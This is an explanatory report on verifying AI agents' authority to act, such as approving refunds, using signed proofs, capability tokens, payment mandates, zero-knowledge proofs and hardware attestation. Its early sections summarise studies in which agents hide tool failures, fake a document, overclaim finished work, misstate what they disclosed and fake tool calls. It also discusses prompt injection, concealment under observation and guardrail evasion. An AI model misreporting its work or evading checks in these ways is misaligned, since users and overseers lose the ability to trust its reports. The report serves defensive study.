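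Sethi and colleagues then told the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before each answer, and listed what counts as a failure. This instruction cut misreporting from 14.1% to 0.9%. Instructions that only told the model to verify the tool's reply worked less well, apparently because they did not give it an acceptable alternative to answering. None of the nine commercial and open-source agent frameworks the researchers examined specifies what a model should do when a tool fails.

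This is good evidence that better interfaces would prevent many false reports with little effort. It comes mostly from one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, although three other models showed similar effects. A shop could also make its approvals system return a clear error whenever it cannot confirm an approval. Sethi and colleagues expect this would help but did not test it.

But agents do not always report a failure, even when the error is clear. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents 200 tasks with broken tools or missing or unsuitable files. In one group of tasks, the agent could not open the file it needed, and the broken tools often returned error messages. The 11 models still gave an answer without mentioning the problem in 62.5% of these runs on average. When asked to download a document that did not exist, they created a fake one and passed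 it off as real in 45% of runs. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained specifically against deception, never faked the document, but it hid failures in most of the other tasks.

The interface was part of the cause here too. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a multiple-choice letter, which left no obvious place to say "I could not open the file". For three models that had done badly, removing this requirement cut the rate of unreported failures from around 90% to between 48% and 73%. Telling the same models not to guess and to report any problem also helped, but they still misreported between a quarter and half of the time. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier.

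OverclaimBench is harder to explain this way, because no tool failed. The agent that opened one proof out of 240 had a record of its own tool calls and did not need to infer a hidden error. A running count of unopened files might have helped it, but Smyth and colleagues did not test that. They did test requiring agents to share the work with subagents, which are other agents they can call on for help. The share of runs with unopened files fell from 57% to about 33%, but the share of those runs with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%. Misleading reports still fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%, because more agents finished the work.

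### Error, training, manipulation or concealment?

A false report can have at least four causes, and they call for different remedies.

An agent can misreport its work by mistake. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14. Better tools and clearer error messages should reduce such mistakes. But innocent mistakes should sometimes make finished work look unfinished, and all nine unsupported reports in *AgentSWE* erred in the agent's favor.

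**Training that rewards apparent success.** Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A scorer that cannot distinguish finished work from a convincing claim of finished work rewards both, and on hard tasks the claim is much easier to produce. Advani's judges preferred a confident false report to an honest report of failure, so they would have rewarded false claims if used as scorers in training.

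According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 94% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs.

Training experiments support the idea but do not settle it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines when rewards for checkable answers teach a model to make claims it cannot support, and proposes a way to predict this before training. Its experiments used small models on fairly simple tasks. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that when the reward covers only the task, training runs with a shared history can still produce models that differ in how readily they admit failure. A developer may therefore lose honest reporting unintentionally.

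**Manipulation by hostile text.** In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains that such text can change which tool an agent uses, what it asks the tool to do, and how it interprets earlier results. A customer's email could persuade the complaints agent that Alice has already approved the refund. OverclaimBench and the tool-failure experiments contained no such attacks, so manipulation cannot explain their results, which also don't show how much worse an attacker could make an agent's reports.

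**Deliberate concealment.** An agent might know that its report is false and intend it to mislead. Some records come close to showing that the agent knew. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. One agent noted that it could not attach a staff handbook to an email, and two steps later wrote in the email that the handbook was attached. Another was handling a refund for a customer with an internal risk flag. It reminded itself not to reveal the flag, revealed it to the customer, and then reported that it had not.

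Even these cases do not establish intent. The agent had access to the relevant fact but may have failed to use it, as people do when they write "see attached" and forget the file. A habit learned in training could also leave the same record as a deliberate lie. Guo and colleagues define deception as a mismatch between what an agent did and what it reported, and neither they nor Smyth and colleagues make claims about intent.

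One way to look for intent is to see whether an agent behaves differently when it expects someone to check. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a quick experiment on a task that Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes cheated on. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a test of agent behaviour. The experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, measured cheating rather than reporting. The model might also have taken the extra line as a hint about what its users wanted.

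The same post suggests that a model can cheat less without reporting more honestly. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on peralice's unfinished benchmark, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But in some runs Fable 5.2 described its solutions with numbers that didn't match its code, and peralice's impression was that it overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5.

The experiments link many false reports to hidden tool failures, but they do not isolate those failures as the cause. In Sethi and colleagues' tests, the replies marked as errors also had different contents from those marked "ok", so the label may not explain the whole gap in results. The experiments can rule out hostile text as a cause in their own tests, but they cannot yet show whether false reports from the large models that companies use come from a trained habit or deliberate concealment.

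None of these studies counted false statements that a manager had approved something, so the payments service has no measured error rate for the exact claim it receives. It can discount the agent's note without knowing what causes false reports, but the cause affects which records it can rely on. An agent that makes mistakes will usually leave an accurate record of its tool calls, while one that is hiding something may alter that record. Smyth and colleagues cite a recent case in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

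## How can a request carry proof that it is authorized?

The payments service does not have to rely on the agent's word if the request comes with a proof that the service can check. This idea was first developed for running a stranger's program safely. In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of a program also supplies a proof that it is safe. As Albert, Arenas and colleagues (2010) explain in *Certificate Size Reduction in Abstraction-Carrying Code*, the supplier does the hard work of finding the proof, and the user only runs a checker, a small program that confirms the proof is valid.

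Albert and colleagues illustrate their variant with a tiny program that returns either 1.0 or 1. The supplier attaches a certificate stating that the result is always a real number. To establish facts like this, the supplier's software may have to go over a program several times, until its conclusions stop changing. The user's checker goes over the program once, using the certificate, and rejects the certificate if that pass changes any of its conclusions. It then compares the certificate with the user's own safety rule. The program passes if the rule requires a real number but fails if it requires an integer, because the certificate doesn't establish that the result is always an integer.

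The user doesn't need to trust the supplier, since a false certificate fails the check. But the user has to set the safety rule, because a supplier who could set it would choose one that is easy to satisfy.

### Deriving the refund from what Alice signed

In 1999 Andrew Appel and Edward Felten applied the same division of labour to access control and called the result proof-carrying authentication. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the typical design, in which an untrusted requester supplies credentials and a logical derivation, and a trusted verifier checks whether the derivation proves that the request is permitted.

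Such proofs need a logic that keeps track of who stated what. Its basic form is "A says s", where A is a person, an organisation or a key, and s is a statement. Ruess and Shankar (2023), in *Evidential Transactions with Cyberlogic*, set out one version, in which the evidence for "A says s" is a signature on s that matches A's public key. The refund needs only a few of its rules:

- "A says s" does not imply s, because people can sign false statements.
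- If s is already established, then "A says s" holds for every A. This looks odd, since A may never have heard of s, but it lets a proof combine A's statements with known facts.
- If A says "s implies t" and A says s, then A says t.

Suppose the shop has signed a statement that gives Alice's public key and lets her approve refunds of up to $500. Let G stand for what she approved at 14:00: one refund on order 81, of up to $200, before 15:00, under the number 5531. The proof then runs as follows:

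1. Alice says G. (Her signature on the approval matches her public key.)
2. The shop says that if Alice says G, then G. (This is the shop's signed statement, applied to a $200 approval.)
3. The shop says that Alice says G. (Line 1 is established, so it holds for the shop too.)
4. The shop says G. (This follows from lines 2 and 3.)
5. The request fits G. (It asks for $120 on order 81 at 14:40, and the service has not yet paid anything under 5531.)
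6. If the shop says G and a request fits G, pay the request. (This is the service's own policy for the shop's account.)
7. Pay $120 on order 81. (This follows from lines 4, 5 and 6.)

The agent can assemble the signed statements and the steps that follow from them, but the service has to check line 5 itself, using its own clock and list of used numbers. The service also has to supply line 6, for the same reason that the user of a program has to supply the safety rule.

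If Alice runs the warehouse, the proof stops at line 1 because the shop has never signed a statement like line 2 for her. If the agent has only a note it wrote itself, signing that note establishes only "the agent says that Alice says G". No rule derives "Alice says G" from that, so the proof cannot start.

A payments service could easily find a seven-line proof by itself, but the method is more useful when authority passes through many parties. In Ruess and Shankar's visa example, a foreign ministry might authorize an embassy, which authorizes a consulate. The consulate asks banks and insurers about the applicant and then signs the visa. A border officer can check the signature without calling the consulate, but may still need to ask whether anyone has revoked the visa recently, because nothing the traveller carries can show that.

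The proof also doesn't establish that the people who signed were honest. If Alice approves a refund for a vase that never broke, all seven lines of the proof still hold.

### Grants that a holder can narrow but not widen

Suppose the complaints agent hands the refund to a second agent that specialises in payments. It would be safer to pass on authority for $120 than for the full $200, but editing Alice's signed approval would invalidate the signature, and asking her for a new one each time would defeat the purpose of delegating. The agent needs a grant that supports attenuation, which means an agent can narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it.

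Macaroons, which a team led by Google researchers introduced in 2014, do this with a keyed hash. This is a hash that nobody can compute without a secret key, and that doesn't reveal the key. With macaroons, the payments service issues the original token, and everyone after that can add limits:

1. The service has a secret key, K. It writes the label "refunds for this shop" and computes T0 = hash(K, label). It gives the shop the label and T0.
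2. Alice adds a limit, using T0 as the key: T1 = hash(T0, "order 81 only").
3. She adds another in the same way: T2 = hash(T1, "at most $200"). She gives the complaints agent the label, both limits in plain text, and T2, but not T0 or T1.
4. The complaints agent computes T3 = hash(T2, "at most $120"). It gives the payments agent the label, all three limits and T3.

The payments agent cannot remove the $120 limit, because a token without it has to end in T2, and nobody can feasibly work back from T3 to T2. It cannot change "$120" to "$1,200" either, because the service recomputes the chain from K, and a chain with altered text would not end in T3. The agent can add limits, but the service checks the request against every limit on the list, so adding "at most $5,000" would not raise the $120 limit.

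The complaints agent still has T2, so the $120 limit binds only the agents further down the chain. A macaroon also doesn't show who added a limit. This is harmless when only the holder's permissions matter, but an auditor who wants to know whether Alice approved the refund would learn more from her signature. The service couldn't use a macaroon to prove to a court what the shop had authorized, because anyone who has K can make one.

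Biscuit, a newer open-source design, uses signatures instead of a shared secret. The issuer signs a first block of rights, which contains a new public key, and gives the holder the token and the matching private key. To add a limit, the holder writes another block containing another new public key, signs it with the private key it received, and passes on the token with only the newest private key. If an agent removes the last block, the token fails the check because the agent never received the private key that matches the shortened token. Any service with the issuer's public key can check a Biscuit but cannot issue one.

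Limits are only useful if the service receiving the request enforces them. *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026) proposes a format in which a grant can have a broad list of permitted actions, with detailed conditions for each action. A service that cannot evaluate the detailed conditions must reject the whole grant rather than fall back on the broad list. Otherwise an agent could escape its limits by finding a service that ignores them.

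### Mandates for agents that shop

Payment companies are building similar grants into online shopping. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed, calls these grants mandates. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, defines a checkout mandate for what the agent may buy and a payment mandate for how it may pay.

Suppose the customer with the broken vase asks a shopping agent to find a replacement for at most $80 while she is at work:

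1. The agent drafts "open" mandates that contain her limits and its own public key. She approves and signs them on a trusted surface, meaning a screen that no language model controls.
2. The agent finds a vase for $72, and the merchant signs the details of the order.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for this purchase. They include a hash of the merchant's signed order, so nobody can use them for a different one.
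4. The company that manages her card details checks the payment mandates against her limits and releases a payment credential.
5. The merchant checks the checkout mandates against her limits and takes the payment. The agent receives signed receipts for the order and the payment.

If she is present when the agent is ready to buy, she can sign the closed mandates herself. In either case, the agent has to work out what she wants, and AP2 does not cover how. If the agent misunderstands her and she signs without reading carefully, her signatures will validly authorize the purchase of the wrong vase.

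AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker and requires ordinary software, not a language model, to do all the checking. But it relies on the agent to follow one important rule. An agent could take the same open mandates to two merchants and buy two vases, so AP2 forbids it to present open mandates again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. An agent manipulated by a hostile web page might ignore that rule.

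It is safer for someone other than the agent to keep count. Wu and colleagues built a small store of single-use grants and sent it 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant. In each of 100 trials, exactly one request succeeded. The store ran in one computer's memory, but merchants who have never dealt with each other would need a shared record. In 2026 EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for payment cards, published a draft framework for such a record. It would let the companies involved in a payment register and look up what a consumer had authorized, including budgets that cover several purchases.

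Mastercard developed a related specification, Verifiable Intent, with Google. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, describes AP2 as a standard way to define and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent as a standard way to represent and verify it as evidence. Verifiable Intent links the user to a cryptographic key, records the limits she set, and can show the merchant and the card issuer different parts of the record to protect her privacy. The limits describe the purchase itself, such as the item, price and card. They don't cover outside conditions, such as whether there is money in the account, a gap noted in an individual proposal in the archive of the Internet Engineering Task Force.

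Both specifications are at an early stage. In mid-2026, AP2 was at version 0.2 and Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* was a draft numbered 0.1. Google and Mastercard have contributed them to the FIDO Alliance, which is using them as the starting point for its own specifications. Governments are no further ahead. In November 2026, Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reported that a World Bank specialist rated public digital services as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, but said the means of confirming that a specific action is within an agent's authority was still "to be built".

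### Receipts that the user signs before the agent starts

Many users reach an agent through the company that owns it. A customer might agree to let an airline's agent read her bookings and change her seat, and the airline then writes the agent's instructions. If the airline later rewrites them so that the agent also sells her upgrades, the main record of what she agreed to is the airline's own.

In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, Nelson (2026) proposes that the person delegating authority sign a receipt before the agent acts. The receipt lists permitted and forbidden actions, sets a time window, and includes a hash of the company's instructions to the agent. It goes into a public log that allows only additions. If the company later changes its instructions, they no longer match the hash. The actions must be listed in machine-readable form, without natural language,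 and the agent may take only those listed as permitted.

Few people could write such a list. Nelson therefore lets the agent first rehearse the task without access to anything real. Software records what the agent tries to use and drafts a list, which the user reviews in plain language. This should produce more accurate lists than guesswork, although users may get into the habit of approving whatever the agent tried.

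The hash covers the instructions that the company declared. Showing that the agent received them requires evidence about the system that ran, and Nelson includes an optional hardware check for this. A related proposal, *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), deals with an organisation's approval of an agent's action, which is closer to the case of Alice's refund.

The proposals by Nelson and Kroehl and *EP Authorization Receipts* are all individual Internet-Drafts, not standards, and people can submit such drafts to the IETF without its endorsement. Each draft expires within six months and carries a notice that it is inappropriate to cite it as anything other than "work in progress". The June 2026 version of Nelson's draft expires on 15 December 2026. Nelson also has a commercial interest in the idea because his company, Authproof, offers a hosted service that implements it.

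### Proving that a rule is met without revealing the facts

The derivation for Alice's refund reveals all of its contents to the payments service, including the shop's statement that she may approve up to $500. The shop may prefer to keep its internal limits private. A zero-knowledge proof could help, because it lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A common illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that their colours differ. The friend hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Someone who can see the colours can always tell whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, that person would have to guess, with about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The friend becomes convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know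 which ball is red.

Modern systems replace the repeated questions with one short file that anyone can check. A programmer translates the rule into a set of equations, called a circuit. The prover's software then solves the equations using the private facts and produces the file, which it could not feasibly have made without a solution. The shop's agent could use such a file to prove that Alice's limit covers the refund without disclosing the limit.

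Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández use such proofs to define authorization as a relation between a public statement and a set of private facts. The public statement contains the agent's identifier, a hash of the request, a hash of the context, the version of the policy, a nonce and a time. The private facts include the agent's secret key, the full request and context, and attributes such as Alice's limit. The context means the circumstances that affect whether the request is allowed, such as the level of risk or the type of system. The proof binds four things, and leaving out any of them makes a particular misuse possible:

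| What the proof binds | What it has to show | Misuse if this is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, which they call the principal | The prover knows the secret key behind the agent's public identifier | The shop's marketing agent uses the complaints agent's proof as its own |
| The request | The private request matches the public hash | A proof for $120 on order 81 pays out $120 on order 18 |
| The context | The private context matches the public hash | A proof from the shop's test system, which has looser rules, releases real money |
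| The policy | The request, context and attributes satisfy the stated version of the policy | A request that breaks the rules goes through, or a proof made under last year's rules passes this year |

These conditions don't specify where the private attributes come from. If one attribute is "a manager approved this" and the agent can fill it in, an agent without approval could enter "yes" and produce a valid proof based only on its own claim. To prevent this, the policy must require something the agent cannot make up, such as Alice's signature, and the circuit must check it.

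The prototype by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández covers part of the relation. It ties each proof to the agent's secret key and to a hash of the agent's whole plan, and checks a fixed policy inside the circuit. It does not bind the context, so it would not by itself stop someone from using a proof from the test system. It also leaves the policy version out of the public statement. Nobody has independently audited the circuit or tried the prototype on a chain of several agents. The security arguments are still informal sketches.

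On a desktop computer, the prototype took an average of 62 milliseconds to prepare the private inputs, 352 to generate the proof and 309 to check it. The proof was 805 bytes long. The total of about 0.7 seconds hardly matters for a refund, but an agent that made 500 tool calls and proved each one separately would spend six minutes on proofs. It could instead prove a whole plan once, but its later actions would then have more room to depart from the plan.

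These timings include starting the software for each run, so they probably overstate how long a continuously running service would take. They also obscure most of the difference between proving and checking times. With this type of proof, checking takes about the same time however complicated the policy is, while proving takes longer as the policy grows. The test policy had only 531 equations, and a company's real refund rules could need many more.

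The method has other drawbacks. Changing the rules can mean building a new circuit. The proofs also depend on a one-time setup that uses secret numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. For Alice's refund, an ordinary signature does the same job and is much simpler. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the added complexity when the facts behind an approval are confidential, such as a patient's diagnosis or a company's credit limit.

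### A valid proof can miss a rule

Suppose the shop's fraud team forbids refunds on orders under investigation, and order 81 is under investigation. The software that collects the rules for the payments service fetches the refund policy but not the fraud team's rule. Every line of the derivation is still correct, but the service pays a refund it should have refused.

*Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) starts from a case in which one policy permits an action and another forbids it. A policy engine, which is software that evaluates requests against rules, receives only the permissive policy and returns "allow". That result is correct for the policy it received, but nobody has shown that the engine received every policy that applied.

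Rules can go missing in ordinary systems. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, skips any policy that produces an error and reports the error separately. If a policy forbidding a request fails this way, Cedar can still allow the request if another policy permits it. Open Policy Agent, another widely used engine, can check the signature on a bundle of rules, but a valid signature on the refund policy doesn't show that the fraud team's rule was unnecessary.

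The danger is greater when the agent assembles the proof, because an agent trying to get a refund will look for permissions and has no reason to look for prohibitions. The "says" logic doesn't help, since adding a statement never invalidates a proof that already works. The fraud team could sign "no refund on order 81", and the seven-line proof would still work. The prohibition has an effect only if the service's policy on line 6 also requires a statement from the fraud team that the order is clear, and someone has to know to include that requirement.

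Wang and colleagues propose deciding which rules are required before fetching any of them. For each kind of action, an independently approved list names the required sources. For refunds, it might name the shop's refund policy and the fraud team's rule. The relying party then checks that it has the right document from each source, including the right issuer, version and hash, and that the engine evaluated exactly this request. If a document is missing, its source is still required, so the action cannot go ahead.

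The scheme distinguishes a refusal from an unresolved case. If the fraud team's server is down, the service doesn't pay the refund, but it also doesn't record that the refund broke a rule. The scheme also stops people from switching between alternatives after seeing the result. If either one manager or two supervisors may approve a refund, someone has to choose which route to use before the evaluation. When a change would add new approvers, those people cannot approve that change.

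The researchers tested the checks in 72 scenarios with each of two policy engines, Open Policy Agent and Cedar, which gave 144 results. Of these, 135 matched what they expected, and most of the other nine fell outside what the system supported or claimed to do. Only six of the 111 matching results that involved running an engine let the action go ahead, so the tests are much better evidence that the checks stop bad requests than that they let good ones through.

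A later review found that the system could still admit a valid payment request after someone deleted a required field from it. The tests had missed this flaw. The second program, which the researchers had written to verify the first, had the same flaw, so agreement between the two was weaker evidence than it seemed. The researchers all work for a security company, Chengdu Havenlon, but they accept that an ordinary policy engine could achieve the same result if trustworthy software around it made the same checks.

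The scheme doesn't check whether the rules themselves give the right answer. When the researchers simulated a faulty engine that allowed a forbidden action, their checks did not necessarily correct it. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández warn that circuits have the same problem, because a valid proof can support a wrong decision if the equations don't match the policy the organisation intended. The fraud team could also open its investigation just after the check, too late for the proof to reflect it.

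The larger limit is that someone has to write the list of required sources. Wang and colleagues assume the list is adequate and acknowledge that no check against it can reveal an authority it leaves out. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) suggests requiring several independent evaluators to approve a high-stakes action. One might check the written rules, another the current state of the system, and another the possible damage. An evaluator that looked up order 81 might notice the investigation even if nobody had listed the fraud team's rule. But this works only if the investigation is recorded somewhere the evaluator looks. If the fraud team has mentioned it only in a meeting, the list will seem complete, the evaluators will approve the payment, and the service will make it.

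## How can a machine prove which software it ran?

Suppose the shop and the payments service agree on a program that checks refunds. It verifies Alice's signature, looks up whether the fraud team is investigating the order, and returns "allow" or "refuse". The program is public, but it needs customer records that the shop will not share, so the shop runs it on a computer rented from a cloud company. The payments service receives a request for $120 on order 81, along with the result "allow". The agent could have written that word without running the program, or somebody at the shop could have removed the fraud check before running it.

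Remote attestation lets the payments service detect both. The computer's hardware records which program was loaded and signs a statement of this with a key that neither the agent nor the shop can reach. A zero-knowledge proof could do a similar job without special hardware, but Bicakci (2026) considers that such proofs still take too much computation for large language models (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*).

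### What the hardware signs

The program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The isolation is meant to keep out even the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that lets several customers share one computer.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for any public program *f* that takes a public input *x* and, if needed, a secret input *s*, and produces an output *r*. Here *f* is the refund check, *x* is the request, *s* is the shop's records and *r* is "allow".

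1. The TEE loads *f* and computes a hash *m* of its code, called the measurement.
2. The program runs and produces *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*).
3. The program computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*) and passes it to the hardware.
4. The hardware signs *m* and *d* together. The signed document is the attestation.
5. The payments service checks the signature, using certificates that lead back to the company behind the TEE. It computes the hash of the published program and compares it with *m*. It then hashes the request and answer it received and compares the result with *d*.

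If someone changes $120 to $1,200, or "refuse" to "allow", *d* no longer matches, and the same happens to *m* if someone removes the fraud check. The shop's records stay private because the attestation does not contain them.

The hardware signs whatever *d* the program supplies, without checking that it is a hash of the request and the answer. The payments service can rely on *d* only because it can read the program's source code and see that the program hashes the real request and answer. A program that supplied a false *d* would have different code, and so a different *m*.

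The secret input needs the same care as the private facts in a zero-knowledge proof, so the program has to check Alice's signature itself. It should also require a signed, dated statement from the fraud team, because the shop could otherwise supply an old list of investigations.

The payments service also has to know that the attestation is recent. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a type of TEE called Nitro Enclaves, whose attestations have an optional field for a nonce, a number used only once. The payments service could send a new nonce with each request and check that the signed attestation contains it. But the nonce shows only that the signature is recent. The hardware measured the program when it loaded, perhaps weeks earlier, and an attacker may have exploited a bug in the program since then.

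### Who compares the hashes?

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (Internet Engineering Task Force, 2023), defines the standard terms. The attester is the system whose condition is being checked, here the shop's rented computer. The verifier judges whether the attester's signed report is acceptable. The relying party, here the payments service, acts on that judgment.

One organization can be both verifier and relying party. The payments service may prefer to hire a verifier, because reports differ between makes of hardware and somebody has to keep the list of acceptable measurements up to date. AWS's key-management service can check Nitro attestations, but AWS tells other companies' services to write their own rules for what to accept.

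Birkholz and colleagues describe two models for verifying a computer's report. In the passport model, the shop's computer sends its report to the verifier, gets back a signed result, and can show that result to several payment companies. In the background-check model, the payments service receives the report and forwards it to the verifier. A passport can save time in showing that the shop's computer is running the right software, but the shop needs a new attestation to show that the check ran on order 81.

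A refund still needs the other checks under either arrangement. According to Birkholz and colleagues, many TEEs have no trustworthy internal clock. The shop could therefore give the program the wrong time, so the payments service still has to check the deadline itself.

A matching measurement also doesn't identify the shop. Anyone can rent a computer, load the published refund program and obtain a genuine attestation. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point about office networks, where a company may want to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer.

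In July 2026 this gap turned out to affect systems already in use, including one that Meta uses for WhatsApp. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into a common way of combining attestation with encrypted connections. A client could verify a legitimate server and still send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

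### Proving that a guardrail ran

Jin and colleagues at Sahara AI and the University of Southern California developed their system for people who use an agent that a stranger runs online. The developer may advertise a guardrail (software that screens the agent's messages or actions) without running it. Publishing the whole agent would prove whether the guardrail runs, but developers often want to keep the agent's instructions secret.

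In Proof-of-Guardrail, a public wrapper program contains the guardrail and handles all of the agent's input and output. The TEE measures the wrapper before the developer loads the private agent, which is the secret input *s*. A user can then confirm that a response passed through the stated guardrail without seeing how the agent works.

The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it in Nitro Enclaves. To test it, they changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification detected every change. Sound hashes and signatures should guarantee this result, so the tests mainly show that the researchers put the parts together correctly.

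Running inside the TEE made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25 to 38% slower. Creating an attestation took about 100 milliseconds and checking it took 5. Someone chatting with an agent would barely notice the attestation, since the responses alone took more than two seconds.

The hourly price of the computer rose 18.5-fold, from $0.0104 to $0.192 (about $8 to $140 a month), mainly because a Nitro enclave needs a larger machine to hold the guardrail's entire software in memory. A shop that pays out thousands of dollars in refunds could easily afford this, but someone running a free chatbot as a hobby might not be able to.

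The guardrails' frequent mistakes are a bigger problem. Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, missed 46% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. Loki, a fact-checking tool, caught 81% of the inaccurate answers but also rejected 39% of the accurate ones. The attestation is valid even when the guardrail is wrong. Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

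Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can deliberately search for its mistakes by trying out different wordings in private until, for example, misleading financial advice gets through. The agent might also get around the guardrail if it can run commands inside the TEE, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only written instructions, not code.

The attestation in the experiments also did not cover the AI models. The wrapper sent messages to Llama Guard through an outside service, so the attestation covered only the code that requested the safety rating. The wrapper can confirm that it has reached the genuine service, but the user still has to trust that service to run the model it advertises.

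The refund check can avoid much of this because a short program inside the TEE can determine exactly whether Alice's signature is valid and whether $120 is less than $200. The guardrails' error rates are more relevant if the shop also asks a language model to judge whether the vase was broken.

Bicakci considers a decision that depends much more on a model's judgment. A public agency might use an AI model to score grant applications and keep its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to them. Bicakci proposes an attested record that links each score to the application, the model and the version of the rules. An auditor could then confirm that the agency had not changed the rules for one applicant. The record would not show that the rules were fair or that the score was right. Applicants cannot read the rules, so they would have to rely on the auditor to know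 what the measurement stands for.

### Attesting what an agent does

Even a perfect record of an AI agent's software is a poor guide to its behaviour. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee how it will behave. If the complaints agent follows hidden instructions in a customer's email, its code and its measurement stay the same.

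One response is to attest the agent's actions instead. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) call this behavioural attestation. They built a system for it, AEGIS, for high-performance computing centres, where many scientists share machines and storage. An agent there usually has all the access of the scientist who started it. If hidden text takes control of the agent, every password and permission is still valid, and the agent can send data out through its normal encrypted connection to its language model.

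Each agent gets a profile, based on what its task requires, that lists the files it may open, the internet addresses it may contact, the programs it may start, how much data it may send and whether it may share data with other agents. AEGIS monitors the agent's requests to the operating system to open, read or write files, connect to the network, send data or start programs. Every second, it sends a signed summary of this activity to a central verifier, which compares the summary with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, cut off its access to shared files, suspend it or shut it down.

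Li and colleagues tested four kinds of attack. The hostile instructions came from a shared data file, a temporary folder that another user's job could write to, or a compromised tool, and in the last case two hijacked agents worked together to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after a median of about half a second. By then the agents had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes. The delay was mostly time spent waiting for the next report, because reports came every second and the attacks began midway between them. With reports every ten seconds, detection took five seconds.

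In separate simulated tests, AEGIS raised no alerts over 42 legitimate actions. This is encouraging, but even if those actions were a random sample of normal work, the result would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, an agent that performs hundreds of legitimate actions a day would set off many false alarms daily.

In the simulated tests, AEGIS also depended on having the right rule for each attack. Li and colleagues switched off four of the checks one at a time, and each time AEGIS missed exactly one of the four attacks. With only rules about file locations, it missed all four. One of the four checks looks for known patterns of malicious text and is off by default, so the default settings caught only three of the attacks. The researchers chose the attacks themselves, and the results don't show how AEGIS would handle an attack nobody had anticipated.

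Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile. A language model can draft the profile from a description of the task, but they say a person should still review it where security matters most.

AEGIS would be less useful for the refund than for a research dataset, because the complaints agent is supposed to contact the payments service and, at the level AEGIS observes, a request for order 18 looks much like a request for order 81. Half a second is also long enough to send a complete refund request. Behavioural attestation could show that the agent had opened payroll files or contacted an unknown server, but the payments service would still have to compare the request with what Alice signed.

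### Whom the payments service still has to trust

An attestation replaces trust in the shop's word with trust in several other parties, including the hardware maker. When a computer starts, each layer of software can measure the next before running it, but nothing measures the bottom layer, so the verifier must trust the manufacturer for that layer. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that anyone who obtains the signing keys, from the device or during manufacturing, can forge reports.

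The cloud provider's role depends on the product. With Nitro Enclaves, AWS runs the computer, measures the program and protects the signing key. Its attestation is good evidence that a shop isn't lying about which program it ran, but it cannot show that AWS itself behaved properly. Intel's and AMD's designs are meant to protect the program even from the cloud provider, and the chip maker vouches for the signature.

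The measured program can have bugs, and they are harder to find in a larger program. Intel's older technology, SGX, protects selected parts of an application, while its newer one, TDX, protects an entire virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) reports that Intel will drop SGX after its next generation of server chips. Companies can move existing software into TDX without rewriting much of it, but the verifier must then vet a whole operating system as well as the refund check.

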